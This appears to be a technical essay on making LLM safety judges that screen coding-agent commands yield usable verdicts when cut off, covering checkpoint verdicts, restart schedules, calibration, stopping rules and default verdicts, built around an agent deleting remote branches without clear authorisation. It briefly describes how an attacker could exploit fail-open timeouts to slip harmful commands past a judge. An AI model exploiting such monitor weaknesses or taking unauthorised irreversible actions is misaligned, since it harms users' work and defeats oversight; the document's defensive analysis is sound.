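# Designing LLM safety judges that give usable verdicts when interrupted

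## What an interrupted safety judge has to deliver

A safety judge is a language model that rules on whether some content or action is acceptable. Companies now commonly use safety judges to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. They also use them to screen commands from coding agents, which are language models that write and run software commands on a user's behalf. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a judge of this kind ruled on commands by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many judges reason at length before they answer, so a judge that runs out of time while reasoning may have no answer.

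The running example is a coding agent that a user asks to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on a software project, stored locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the remote branches, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from the company's incident log, gives three reasons to block the command: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Claude Code's default rules, in the extract that the blogger Simon Willison published, list deleting remote branches among the actions to deny.

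Now suppose the command waits while the judge reasons, and time runs out halfway through. The judge has written that the command deletes branches and that the user asked for a clean-up. It has not yet addressed whether "old branches" includes the remote ones, but the system still has to do something with the command.

### Why the verdict comes last

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, appends it and starts again. A judge that reasons first spends most of these steps on a reasoning trace, the text it writes for itself before it answers. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes the arrangement as

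$$P(r, y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \cdot P(y \mid x, r)$$

where *x* is the material under judgment, *r* the trace of *T* tokens and *y* the verdict. The last factor depends on the whole trace, so a judge that stops at token *T*/2 has half a trace and no *y* at all. The wait is not trivial even for guard models, which developers train only for this task. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds per item for a guard that reasons and 0.067 for one that does not, on the same type of graphics processor.

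Putting the verdict before the explanation limits the harm from an interruption, because the verdict is out after one step. But each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the judge computes this verdict without any written reasoning, and the explanation that follows can contradict it without changing it. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports such contradictions in judges that choose the better of two answers. On 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the model, the judge opened with the letter of one answer and then concluded from its reasoning that the other was better.

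They also forced judges to choose an answer with their first token when the judges would otherwise have begun with something else. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the choice 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write first. Almost every reversal came from the judge picking whichever answer appeared first. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs either way.

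Findings differ on how much a judge loses by not reasoning. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when the prompt forbade a rationale. On the harder comparisons, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, degraded by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 held up. Na found almost no loss in safety moderation. A small model scored 81.35 out of 100 when trained with reasoning and 81.42 when trained without it, and resampling the reasoning changed a reasoning guard's verdict on only about 5% of inputs. Those tests are short labelling tasks, though, and Na expects reasoning to help where a policy takes several steps to apply. The branch deletion looks like such a case because the judge has to work out what the command does, what the user authorised, and whether that authorisation covers the command.

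A judge that reasons first can still give a verdict at any moment if the system around it prompts it for one. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stop a reasoning trace after any sentence, insert the marker that ends the thinking, add the opening words of an answer and let the model complete it. The completed answer is a checkpoint verdict, and the original reasoning can continue from where it stopped. Repeating the procedure after every sentence gives a series of answers *A*₀, *A*₁, … *A*ₙ, where *A*₀ is the answer with no reasoning.

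### Three events under one name

Engineers use "interruption" for three events that call for different remedies.

In one kind of interruption, the judge has all the material, but a deadline or token limit cuts its reasoning short. The branch example, as told above, is of this kind. A checkpoint verdict can draw on the partial reasoning trace. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hard interrupt, which forces an immediate answer, from a soft one, which asks the model to hurry.

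The material may also be incomplete when the judge has to rule. A monitor, meaning a judge that watches a running system, may see only part of an answer that another model is still writing. Or it may have seen the agent list the remote branches but not yet the command that deletes them. More reasoning does not fix this, though waiting might. A related problem is material that changes while the judge is reasoning, such as when the user adds "only the local ones". Wu and colleagues test this kind of change separately.

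The remaining event is a missing verdict, which occurs when the connection drops, the server is overloaded, or the judge's output is unreadable. An offline evaluation can simply retry, because nobody is waiting. The pipeline in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, sends a failed or invalid judgment back for up to three attempts. When a command is waiting for the verdict, the judge can retry only until the deadline.

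A judge interrupted while reasoning returns no verdict unless its designer has included a checkpoint. *SLMJury* (2026) gives an example in which models that always reason were limited to ten tokens, used all ten on reasoning, and returned no verdict.

### The terms, with numbers

A verdict is the judge's output: allow, block or, where the design permits, abstain. The budget is the limit on the judge's work, in seconds or tokens. It can be ten tokens, as in that *SLMJury* test, or about 128,000, the cap on each call in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. The default verdict is what the system does when the judge has returned nothing. It either fails closed, blocking the command, or fails open, letting it run.

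For example, a judge with enough time might block 80 of 100 harmful commands and 45 of 900 harmless ones. Its false-negative rate, the share of harmful commands it lets through, is 20%, and its recall, the share it blocks, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless commands it blocks, is 5%. Its precision, the share of blocked commands that are harmful, is 80 in 125, or 64%. The F1 score balances recall against precision. It is twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

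Now let the same judge return nothing on every fifth command, harmful and harmless alike. The default verdict fills the gaps:

| | Harmful commands let through | Harmless commands blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge always finishes | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.71 |
| One in five times out, fail open | 36 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 0.64 |
| One in five times out, fail closed | 16 of 100 | 216 of 900 | 0.42 |

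The F1 score is a poor basis for choosing the default, because it is higher for failing open even though failing open lets through more than twice as many harmful commands as failing closed. The example also assumes that timeouts happen at random, which probably makes both defaults look better than they would in practice. Tricky commands are likely to need longer traces, and anyone who wants to get a command past a system that fails open has a reason to make it tricky.

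A judge is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often harm occurs. If it gives 200 commands a 70% probability of harm, about 140 of them should turn out harmful. If only 100 do, the judge overstates the danger at that score, and a rule such as "block at 70% or above" will stop more harmless work than its author intended.

### Algorithms that a caller can stop

In the 1987 workshop paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz objected to treating a computation as worthless unless it finishes, and wanted methods whose value falls gradually as the available time shrinks. In an example relevant to safety judges, a system is advising on an intensive-care patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly falls. A stored default rule can then be worth more than anything the system could still compute.

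Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term *anytime algorithm* in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever it has to stop, and its answers improve in a well-behaved way the longer it runs. Its performance profile is the curve of expected answer quality against running time. Dean and Boddy describe a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt. The objects appear at irregular intervals, and the robot must classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt.

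Dean and Boddy include a "one-shot improvement" profile, in which the value is zero up to a fixed time and constant from then on. A system with this profile carries out a default reaction when it has less time than that. A judge that reasons first and has no checkpoints fits this profile closely. Dean and Boddy thought the profile satisfactory mainly where the available time hardly varies, which they considered somewhat rare. Their model differs from the judge's situation in that it sets the value of not reacting at exactly zero. The judge has no neutral option when a command is waiting, because the command either runs or doesn't, and either outcome can be a mistake.

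*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two types of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment, without warning, and still return an answer. A contract algorithm needs to know its running time in advance and may return nothing before then, although running it repeatedly with longer and longer times makes it interruptible with a bounded time overhead. A judge whose prompt sets a limit of 500 tokens is roughly a contract algorithm, if it keeps to the limit. An ordinary reasoning judge doesn't meet even the contract definition, because its running time isn't set in advance.

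Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), the standard survey of the field, lists properties that anytime algorithms should have. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) restates four of them for classifiers, which include safety judges. Interruptibility means that an answer is available at any time. Monotonicity means that quality never falls as time passes, and consistency means that quality correlates with the time spent. Diminishing returns means that the largest gains come early. Zilberstein's list also includes recognizable quality, which means that the algorithm can determine how good its current result is while it runs.

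### A verdict does not show whether it is right

Unlike the optimizers that the theory was developed for, a judge does not have recognizable quality. A route planner may not know how far its best route is from the shortest possible one, but it can compare the lengths of any two routes and keep the shorter, so its answer never gets worse. A judge that would allow the deletion after 200 tokens and block it after 400 has no similar way to compare its two verdicts. Only the true label would show which one is right, and the system uses a judge because it doesn't have that label.

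Jazbec and colleagues tested an image classifier that can give an answer at several depths of its network. Average accuracy rose at every depth, but on about 30% of the test images the classifier had the right answer at one depth and a wrong one at a later depth. On about a quarter of the images, the probability of the right class dropped by at least 0.5 at some point. A judge whose average accuracy rises in the same way could still go from a right verdict to a wrong one on the branch deletion. Their simplest remedy is to keep the most confident answer so far, which helps only to the extent that more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

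Reasoning traces have the same problem. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries, averaged over all their tasks. But traces on multiple-choice and numeric questions contained about three brief flips each, in which the model left an answer and returned to it within a few sentences. Interrupting the model during a flip yields an answer it was about to drop. Datta and colleagues filter out flips by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several consecutive sentences. This rule works live because it doesn't depend on later text. Answers hardly changed when the task was to pick a tool for an agent. None of these tasks is safety judging, and it is unclear which of them safety judging most resembles.

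Fixed rules such as "keep the first answer" or "keep the last" do not solve the problem either. In the puzzle experiments of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reasoning models often found the right solution to easy puzzles early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately harder puzzles, they explored wrong solutions before finding the right one.

*ChainSearch* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's internal states can partly indicate whether its reasoning is on the right track, although shifting those states along the same directions did not reliably improve the reasoning. Such a readout requires access to the model's internals, which providers of the strongest commercial models do not offer.

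That leaves stated confidence as the usual substitute, which is also flawed. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), written reasoning settles the verdict before the model states it, so the probability of the verdict token reveals little about how close the decision was. Na found that a reasoning guard's scores clustered near 0 and 1. At a threshold that blocked 1% of harmless items, that guard caught 10.1% of the harmful ones, while a small classifier that did no reasoning caught 44.8%.

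### Four requirements

A judge that may lose its time halfway has to satisfy four requirements.

1. A verdict exists early. The system can draw an allow or a block from the judge soon after it starts, and the share of interruptions that yield a readable verdict is the figure to look for.
2. The verdict tends to improve. Later verdicts should be right more often than earlier ones. No judge can promise this for a particular command, so a test should also count the cases that went from right to wrong.
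3. The confidence is accurate at each cut. Calibration on finished traces is no evidence about half-finished ones. Of the verdicts that a judge holds with 95% confidence after 200 tokens, about 95% should be right.
4. The default is deliberate. Somebody has chosen, for each kind of action, whether silence from the judge means allow or block, and has priced both errors. Deleting a team's remote branches may destroy work for good, while a mistaken block, by Anthropic's account, usually costs the agent one retry. For this command the default should be to block.

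## Restarting a judge with doubled time limits

Some judges keep to a time limit but return nothing until the limit is up. A standard way to get early verdicts from such a judge is to restart it repeatedly, doubling the limit each time. The system runs the judge with a limit of one second, then starts it again from scratch with two seconds, then four, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the verdict of the last run that finished. Russell and Zilberstein proposed this sequence in 1991 for contract algorithms in general.

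Suppose the judge in the branch example works this way, and the connection drops just before second 15. The runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds have finished, but the 8-second run is still about to end, so the system has a verdict based on 4 seconds of reasoning. A judge that knew its deadline from the start could have reasoned for almost 15 seconds, about 3.75 times as long. Of the roughly 11 seconds lost, 3 went to the first two runs, whose verdicts the third run replaced, and about 8 went to the unfinished run.

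### Where the factor of four comes from

The usual measure of this loss is the acceleration ratio. Let *Q*ₐ(*t*) be the quality of the judge's verdict when its limit is *t*, and *Q*ᵦ(*t*) the quality of the verdict that the restarting system can return at time *t*. Bernstein and colleagues define the acceleration ratio of a schedule as the smallest *r* for which

$$Q_B(t) \ge Q_A(t/r) \quad \text{for all } t > 1$$

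whichever contract algorithm the system runs. If *L*(*t*) is the length of the longest run finished before time *t*, they show that *r* is simply the largest value that *t*/*L*(*t*) reaches or approaches. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, read the ratio as a hardware requirement: a processor *r* times as fast would make up for not knowing the deadline.

The fraction *t*/*L*(*t*) rises while a run is under way and drops when the run ends, so the worst moment for an interruption is just before the end of a run. After *n* finished runs, the latest one had 2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds. The next run has 2ⁿ seconds and would end at second 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The ratio just before that moment is

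$$\frac{2^{n+1}-1}{2^{n-1}} = 4 - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

This gives a ratio of 3 for *n* = 1, 3.5 for *n* = 2, the example's 3.75 for *n* = 3, and 3.875 for *n* = 4. The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. It also depends a lot on when the interruption comes. Just after second 15, the 8-second run would have been complete and the ratio would have been under 2.

Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each limit is *a* times the one before, the ratio tends to *a*²/(*a* − 1), which is lowest at *a* = 2. Multiplying by either 1.5 or 3 gives 4.5. Slower growth puts more time into runs that later runs replace, and faster growth puts more time into the run that gets interrupted. Adding a fixed amount each time is far worse. With limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the ratio is 11.55 just before the end of the 21st run, and it keeps growing.

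Could some cleverer sequence do better than 4? Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that none can on a single processor. The argument that Bernstein and colleagues later gave for any number of processors becomes short when there is only one. Let *H*ₖ be the time at which run *k* ends, and assume that each run is longer than the last. Run *k* took *H*ₖ − *H*ₖ₋₁, and a schedule with ratio *r* has to keep to that ratio even just before run *k* + 1 ends, so

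$$H_{k+1} \le r\,(H_k - H_{k-1})$$

Write *P*ₖ for *H*ₖ/*H*ₖ₋₁ and divide both sides by *H*ₖ:

$$P_{k+1} \le r\left(1 - \frac{1}{P_k}\right)$$

If *r* is below 4, the quadratic *P*² − *rP* + *r* has no real root and is always positive, so the right-hand side is smaller than *P*ₖ. *P*ₖ would therefore fall with every run. Since it can't go below 1, it would converge to a limit *d* with *d* ≤ *r*(1 − 1/*d*). But then *d*² − *rd* + *r* would be at most 0, which is impossible because the quadratic is always positive. So *r* must be at least 4.

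According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are also the only ones that achieve the bound of 4 under mild assumptions. The bound applies only once the first run has finished. If the judge loses its connection before then, it has nothing to return, so the system still needs a default verdict.

### More processors, or some knowledge of the deadline

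Copies of a judge can run side by side. For *m* processors, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

which is 4 for one processor, about 2.60 for two and about 1.87 for four, and tends to 1 as *m* grows. The schedule that achieves it deals out the runs in turn, each (*m* + 1)^(1/*m*) times as long as the one before. With two processors the factor is √3, so the first processor takes runs of 1, 3 and 9 seconds and the second takes runs of about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6. The gain is in waiting time only. Four processors at a ratio of 1.87 use about 7.5 processor-seconds for each second of useful reasoning, nearly twice the cost of one processor at its worst.

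Knowing the deadline helps more, because if only a fixed timeout can stop the judge, the system needs no restart schedule and can give the whole limit to one run. Real deadlines are usually less certain. The number of tokens a judge can produce before a timeout varies, since a busy server generates fewer tokens per second, and connections can drop without notice.

If the system knows how likely each deadline is and knows the judge's performance profile, it can choose run lengths that maximise the expected quality of the verdict. Zilberstein and colleagues showed how to do this by treating each choice of run length as a step in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Kamali point out that such a schedule does well on average for the assumed distribution of deadlines but has no worst-case guarantee.

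*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes schedules that use a distribution of likely deadlines while keeping the worst case at 4. Run lengths still double, but the system picks the first length so that later runs tend to end shortly before the likely deadlines. If the distribution is right, the mean deadline divided by the mean length of the last finished run can be brought arbitrarily close to 4 ln 2 (about 2.77), or lower for some distributions. Trying only four starting lengths guarantees a ratio of at most about 3.03. For the least favourable distributions, no schedule that keeps the worst case at 4 can get below 2.77.

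A schedule built around a single predicted deadline has a ratio of 2 if the prediction is exactly right, but the ratio can nearly double if the deadline comes slightly early. For a predicted deadline of 15 seconds, the schedule has a 7.5-second run ending at second 15. If the deadline comes at 14.9 seconds instead, the longest finished run is only 3.75 seconds, and the ratio is back to almost 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore schedule the run to end before the predicted deadline. Ending it 10% early raises the ratio to 2.22 when the prediction is right, but the run is then finished in time for any deadline from 13.5 seconds on. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) extends the method to predictions that improve while the schedule is running.

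### Continuing the trace instead

If a judge reasons in text, the system can draw checkpoint verdicts from its partial trace, so it is too pessimistic to assume, as we have so far, that an unfinished run is worthless. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* that continuing the trace reuses the computation already spent.

We can roughly estimate how much this could save by assuming a 4,000-token trace with a ten-token verdict after every 500 tokens. The eight verdicts add 80 tokens, or 2% of the trace. The table compares these verdicts with restarts limited to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, assuming each interruption comes just before a restarted run would have ended.

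| Tokens written before the interruption | Last finished restart | Reasoning behind the latest checkpoint verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Just under 3,500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Just under 7,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 (trace complete) |

Restarting the judge takes 7,500 tokens to deliver a verdict based on 4,000 tokens, while continuing one trace with checkpoints takes 4,080. These interruption times are the worst for restarts, but checkpoints also do better at other times, except for brief ties at the start and once both have finished.

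The 2% doesn't include the tokens in the text that prompts each verdict, though. It also leaves out any reasoning the model writes between the interruption and its answer, which it can do in the set-up that Wu and colleagues describe. And if the original trace has to wait while the model writes each verdict, the final verdict arrives later.

The overhead also depends on whether the server keeps the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. With the cache, the server can add a short question at the end without processing everything again. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured the time saved in a related task, detecting harmful prompts by computing how probable a model finds certain refusing and agreeing openings to its reply. Across eight models, the check took 0.003 to 0.015 seconds with the cache and 0.02 to 0.25 seconds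 without it, a difference of 5 to 16 times. In the example above, a server that discarded the cache would have to process 18,000 tokens of old reasoning over the eight checkpoints, as well as eight copies of the material under judgment. Models read text much faster than they write it, so the overhead is smaller than these token counts suggest, but it is still far more than 2%.

Frequent checkpoints add a lot of computation even with the cache. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) forced an answer of up to 24 tokens at every paragraph break while three models worked on mathematics problems. This added 45 to 85% to the tokens in the trace and 43 to 83% to the computation. These figures are higher than 2% mostly because the checkpoints were closer together. If a forced answer and the text that prompts it took 30 tokens,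 checkpoints every 500 tokens would add 6% to the tokens.

The comparison also treats 1,000 tokens of reasoning as equally useful in both designs, which may understate the value of restarts. A contract algorithm plans its work to finish within its limit. A judge told it has 500 tokens can go straight to whether "old branches" covers the remote ones, while a judge 500 tokens into a long trace may still be describing what the command does. So a short run could give a better verdict than a long trace cut at the same length. The size of this effect in safety judges would have to be measured, because the scheduling theory doesn't predict it.

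Whether restarting makes sense depends on how the judge keeps to its limit. Many models don't reliably stop at 500 tokens when prompted to, and simply cutting them off can leave no verdict, as in *SLMJury*. If the system cuts the trace and forces an answer, it already has a checkpoint, so starting over makes little sense. Restarts are better mainly when the judge actually plans for its limit, or when the model provider doesn't let the caller resume a trace.

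### If a longer run can give a worse verdict

Bernstein and colleagues assume that an algorithm's performance profile never falls, so they can treat the longest finished run as the best one. This assumption is doubtful for safety judges. *SLMJury*, which compares ten-token verdicts with verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens, is one source of evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy.

Suppose a judge is right on 90% of commands with a 4-second limit but only 80% with an 8-second limit, perhaps because longer reasoning leads it to far-fetched concerns. The 8-second run ends at second 15, so an interruption at second 16 returns a verdict with 80% accuracy. The guarantee about time still holds, since the last finished run had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, but the guarantee of at least the accuracy of a 4-second run does not. An interruption at second 14 would have returned the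 4-second run's verdict, with 90% accuracy.

An engineer who has measured such a curve on labelled commands can keep average accuracy from falling by stopping the schedule at the 4-second run. Individual commands are harder because the proof assumes that accuracy never falls with more time on any single problem. A verdict on one command is either right or wrong, so a judge that is right at one limit would have to be right at every longer one. The image classifier that Jazbec and colleagues tested often broke the equivalent condition. If accuracy can fall on individual commands but never falls on average, the proof guarantees only that, over many commands with the same deadline, the restarting judge is at least as accurate on average as a judge with a quarter of the time.

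The theory also assumes that no information carries over between runs. Bernstein and colleagues mention contract-like algorithms that save information from one run to speed up the next, but their model does not cover these. A judge could do this by reading its earlier trace before restarting. This might improve on the factor of four, but the judge might also repeat its earlier mistake.

One possible advantage of separate runs over checkpoints is that each new run has another chance to read the user's request correctly. If a single trace misreads the request near the beginning, every later checkpoint verdict may repeat the mistake. A system that has finished runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds could compare the three verdicts and block the deletion if any two disagree. Russell and Zilberstein's doubling schedule, as designed, discards the first two. It is unclear how much keeping them would help, because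 runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and resampling rarely changed the verdict in Na's moderation tests.

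## Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost

Even with no deadline, a judge should stop reasoning at some point. If the agent in the branch example had asked to list the files in a folder, a minute of reasoning would be wasted, but deleting the remote branches may well justify a minute. Researchers call the choice of how long to think metareasoning. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort inference takes from rationality that accounts for them.

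Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built their account of metareasoning around the value of computation. For a safety judge, the value of thinking for *t* more seconds is

$$\text{VOC}(t) = L_{\text{now}} - \mathbb{E}[L_t] - D(t)$$

where *L*ₙₒᵥᵥ is the expected loss if the judge rules now, *L*ₜ the expected loss if it rules after *t* more seconds, and *D*(*t*) the cost of the delay. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, gives two cases in which a computation is not worth doing: its time costs more than it gains, or it cannot make a difference. A judge that only becomes surer of the verdict it was going to give anyway has gained nothing.

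### The blocking threshold

Horvitz and colleagues use the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. Putting her on a ventilator she doesn't need risks a long hospital stay and pneumonia, but withholding one when her lungs are failing risks cardiac arrest. The two options are equally good at some probability of respiratory failure, *p*\*, and the system should recommend the ventilator only above it.

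A safety judge has a threshold of the same kind. Let *p* be the probability that a command is harmful, *C*_FP the cost of a needless block and *C*_FN the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is a mistake only if the command is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*_FP. The expected loss from allowing the command is *pC*_FN. Setting the two equal gives

$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

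Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a needless block and 50 to a missed harm. Then *p*\* is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the judge should block even a command that is 97% likely to be harmless.

Now suppose the judge has reasoned for a while about the branch deletion and puts *p* at 0.10. It blocks, with an expected loss of 0.90, because allowing the command would have an expected loss of 5. It has yet to work out whether "old branches" includes the remote ones. With probability 1/6, further thinking will suggest that the user meant only the local branches, which raises *p* to 0.55. Otherwise it will turn up an earlier message that covers the remote branches, which lowers *p* to 0.01. At 0.55 the judge still blocks, with an expected loss of 0.45. At 0.01 it allows the command, with an expected loss of 0.50. The expected loss after thinking is therefore

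$$\tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) + \tfrac{5}{6}(0.50) \approx 0.49$$

and the thinking is worth about 0.41 before the delay is counted. All of this gain comes from the cases where *p* falls to 0.01, because only there does the verdict change.

Delay has to be measured in the same units as the harm from a wrong verdict. If the only harm from a needless block is that the agent spends 30 seconds retrying, each second of waiting does 1/30 as much harm as a needless block, and the thinking is worth it only if it takes less than about 12 seconds.

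The two possible results, 0.55 and 0.01, average 0.10 when weighted by their chances. This average must equal a calibrated judge's current probability, because if more thinking would raise the probability on average, the current one would be too low. Horvitz and colleagues likewise argue that a system that must act immediately should use the mean of the probabilities it might reach with more time.

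### A chance of interruption

Let *r* be the chance that the judge is interrupted before it finishes thinking, and assume that its first verdict then stands. The expected loss is 0.90*r* + 0.49(1 − *r*), so the gain from thinking falls from 0.41 to 0.41(1 − *r*), or about 0.33 if one run in five is interrupted. Thinking never makes the verdict worse on average here, but the time spent waiting is lost whether or not the judge is interrupted.

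This depends on keeping the first verdict. If the system discards it and fails open, an interruption has an expected loss of 5. Thinking longer is then worse than ruling immediately whenever *r* is above about 9%, even if waiting itself adds no loss.

The factor (1 − *r*) also assumes that interruptions are equally likely whatever the judge is about to find. If they happen only when *p* would have risen to 0.55, the judge keeps the whole gain of 0.41, because its first verdict was already a block. But if a missed harm counts as a loss of only 4, the threshold is 0.20, so at *p* = 0.10 the judge's first verdict is to allow. Thinking is then worth about 0.29, all of it from blocking commands for which *p* rises to 0.55. An attacker who can make the judge run out of time on exactly those commands removes the entire gain. Keeping the first verdict after an interruption is therefore much safer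 when that verdict is a block.

### Looking only one step ahead

A simple stopping rule is to compare ruling now with ruling after one more step of thinking. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call this rule myopic. They prove that it is optimal if evaluating it takes negligible time and if, once another step is not worth taking, no later step is either. The second condition holds when quality improves with time, each improvement is worth no more than the one before, and the penalty for each further moment never falls.

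Safety judging can easily violate that condition. Small changes in *p* have no value until *p* crosses the blocking threshold, so several useful reasoning steps may each appear worthless when judged alone. Hansen and Zilberstein mention an inference algorithm with a similar problem, whose expected improvement is flat at first and substantial later.

For example, suppose the branch deletion takes two steps of reasoning, each with a delay cost of 0.05. In the first step, the judge reads the command closely. This has a 10% chance of raising *p* from 0.10 to 0.64 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.04. Both values are above the threshold of 0.02, so the judge would block either way, and the step's value under the one-step rule is −0.05. A judge that follows the rule therefore blocks without taking the step. But if *p* fell to 0.04, a second step that checks the user's request would have a 90%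 chance of lowering it to 0.01, where the judge can allow the command, and a 10% chance of raising it to 0.31. We assume that no further reasoning would change the verdict at 0.64.

Hansen and Zilberstein's method finds the better policy by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the last possible step. It needs a dynamic performance profile: for each level of quality, the probabilities of the levels that the algorithm could reach by running longer. For a judge, *p* can stand in for quality, because together with the two costs it gives the expected loss of the best available verdict. Write ℓ(*p*) for that loss and *c* for the delay cost of a step. The method, restated here in terms of losses, computes

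$$V(p,t) = \min\left\{\ell(p),\; c + \sum_{p'} \Pr(p' \mid p)\, V(p', t+1)\right\}$$

The term on the left is the loss from stopping. The term on the right is the loss from taking another step and choosing well from then on. In the example, this gives:

| Where the judge is | Expected loss if it stops | Expected loss if it continues | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step, *p* = 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.41 | Stop and block |
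| After one step, *p* = 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.57 | Continue |
| At the start, *p* = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Continue |

Looking two steps ahead saves about 0.30 compared with the one-step rule. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives a similar recursion for reinforcement-learning systems that can refine a computation several times before acting. There too, without further assumptions, the system has to compare stopping with the best result it could still reach, net of the cost of reaching it, rather than with the gain from the next step alone.

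### When to check progress

The recursion assumes that *p* is available after every step without extra computation. With a reasoning judge, the system has to force an answer from the unfinished trace to get *p*, which takes tokens. Hansen and Zilberstein extend the method to this case by adding a fixed cost *C* for each check. The policy then sets how much longer to run the algorithm, and whether to check the result after that time or act on it without checking.

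In the example, running both steps without a check in between has an expected loss of 0.603. Checking after the first step lowers this to 0.598, not counting the delay from the check itself. The saving is only 0.005 because *p* is 0.64 at the check just one time in ten, and only then does the judge skip the second step, which would add 0.05 to the loss. If a step is 500 tokens and a check takes 30, the check adds about 0.003 to the loss and is just worth running. If a step is 200 tokens and still adds 0.05, the check adds 0.0075, and the judge should run both steps without it.

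A checkpoint also provides a verdict if the judge is cut off, a benefit this calculation leaves out. It adds nothing here because the judge would block both before and after the first step. Where the verdict might change from allow to block, this benefit could justify checks that take too much computation to be worth running only to decide when to stop.

Hansen and Zilberstein's optimality proof also requires that future progress depend only on the state the policy uses. Two traces can both have *p* = 0.04 when the judge has examined the user's request in only one of them. More thinking may help a lot in the trace where it hasn't and not at all in the other, but a policy based on *p* alone treats them the same. The designer can add to the state, such as which questions the judge has answered, but estimating future progress then takes more data.

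### Learned stopping rules for reasoning models

Since 2024, several groups have applied these ideas to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) includes the value of computation in the training reward. This penalizes unnecessary reasoning, so the model learns to reason only when it helps.

In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a small add-on that decides at the end of each paragraph whether to stop. To train it, they made the model answer after every paragraph of reasoning on about 40,000 mathematics problems and graded each answer. The add-on's reward is the accuracy of the answer minus λ times the number of tokens used. At λ = 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. The resulting traces were 20 to 60%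 shorter, with little loss of accuracy.

They also prove that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even if the confidence is exactly right and the designer has picked the best possible level, because confidence in the current answer doesn't measure how much further reasoning could improve it. Using their method for a safety judge would require replacing accuracy with separate penalties for missed harms and needless blocks, since a judge trained on accuracy alone would treat the two as equally bad.

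A judge could also stop because it is unlikely to reach a good verdict. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a value to a fallback, such as asking a human expert, and end the reasoning when the estimated chance of a correct final answer drops below that value. For the branch deletion, the fallback might be to ask the user which branches to delete. On hard math problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When it could abandon 90% of the problems, it was right on 64% of those it answered, compared with 34% for other methods at the same abandonment rate. The rule can abandon a trace that would have recovered, and the researchers prove that it beats checking at one fixed point only if such recoveries don't occur or don't matter enough.

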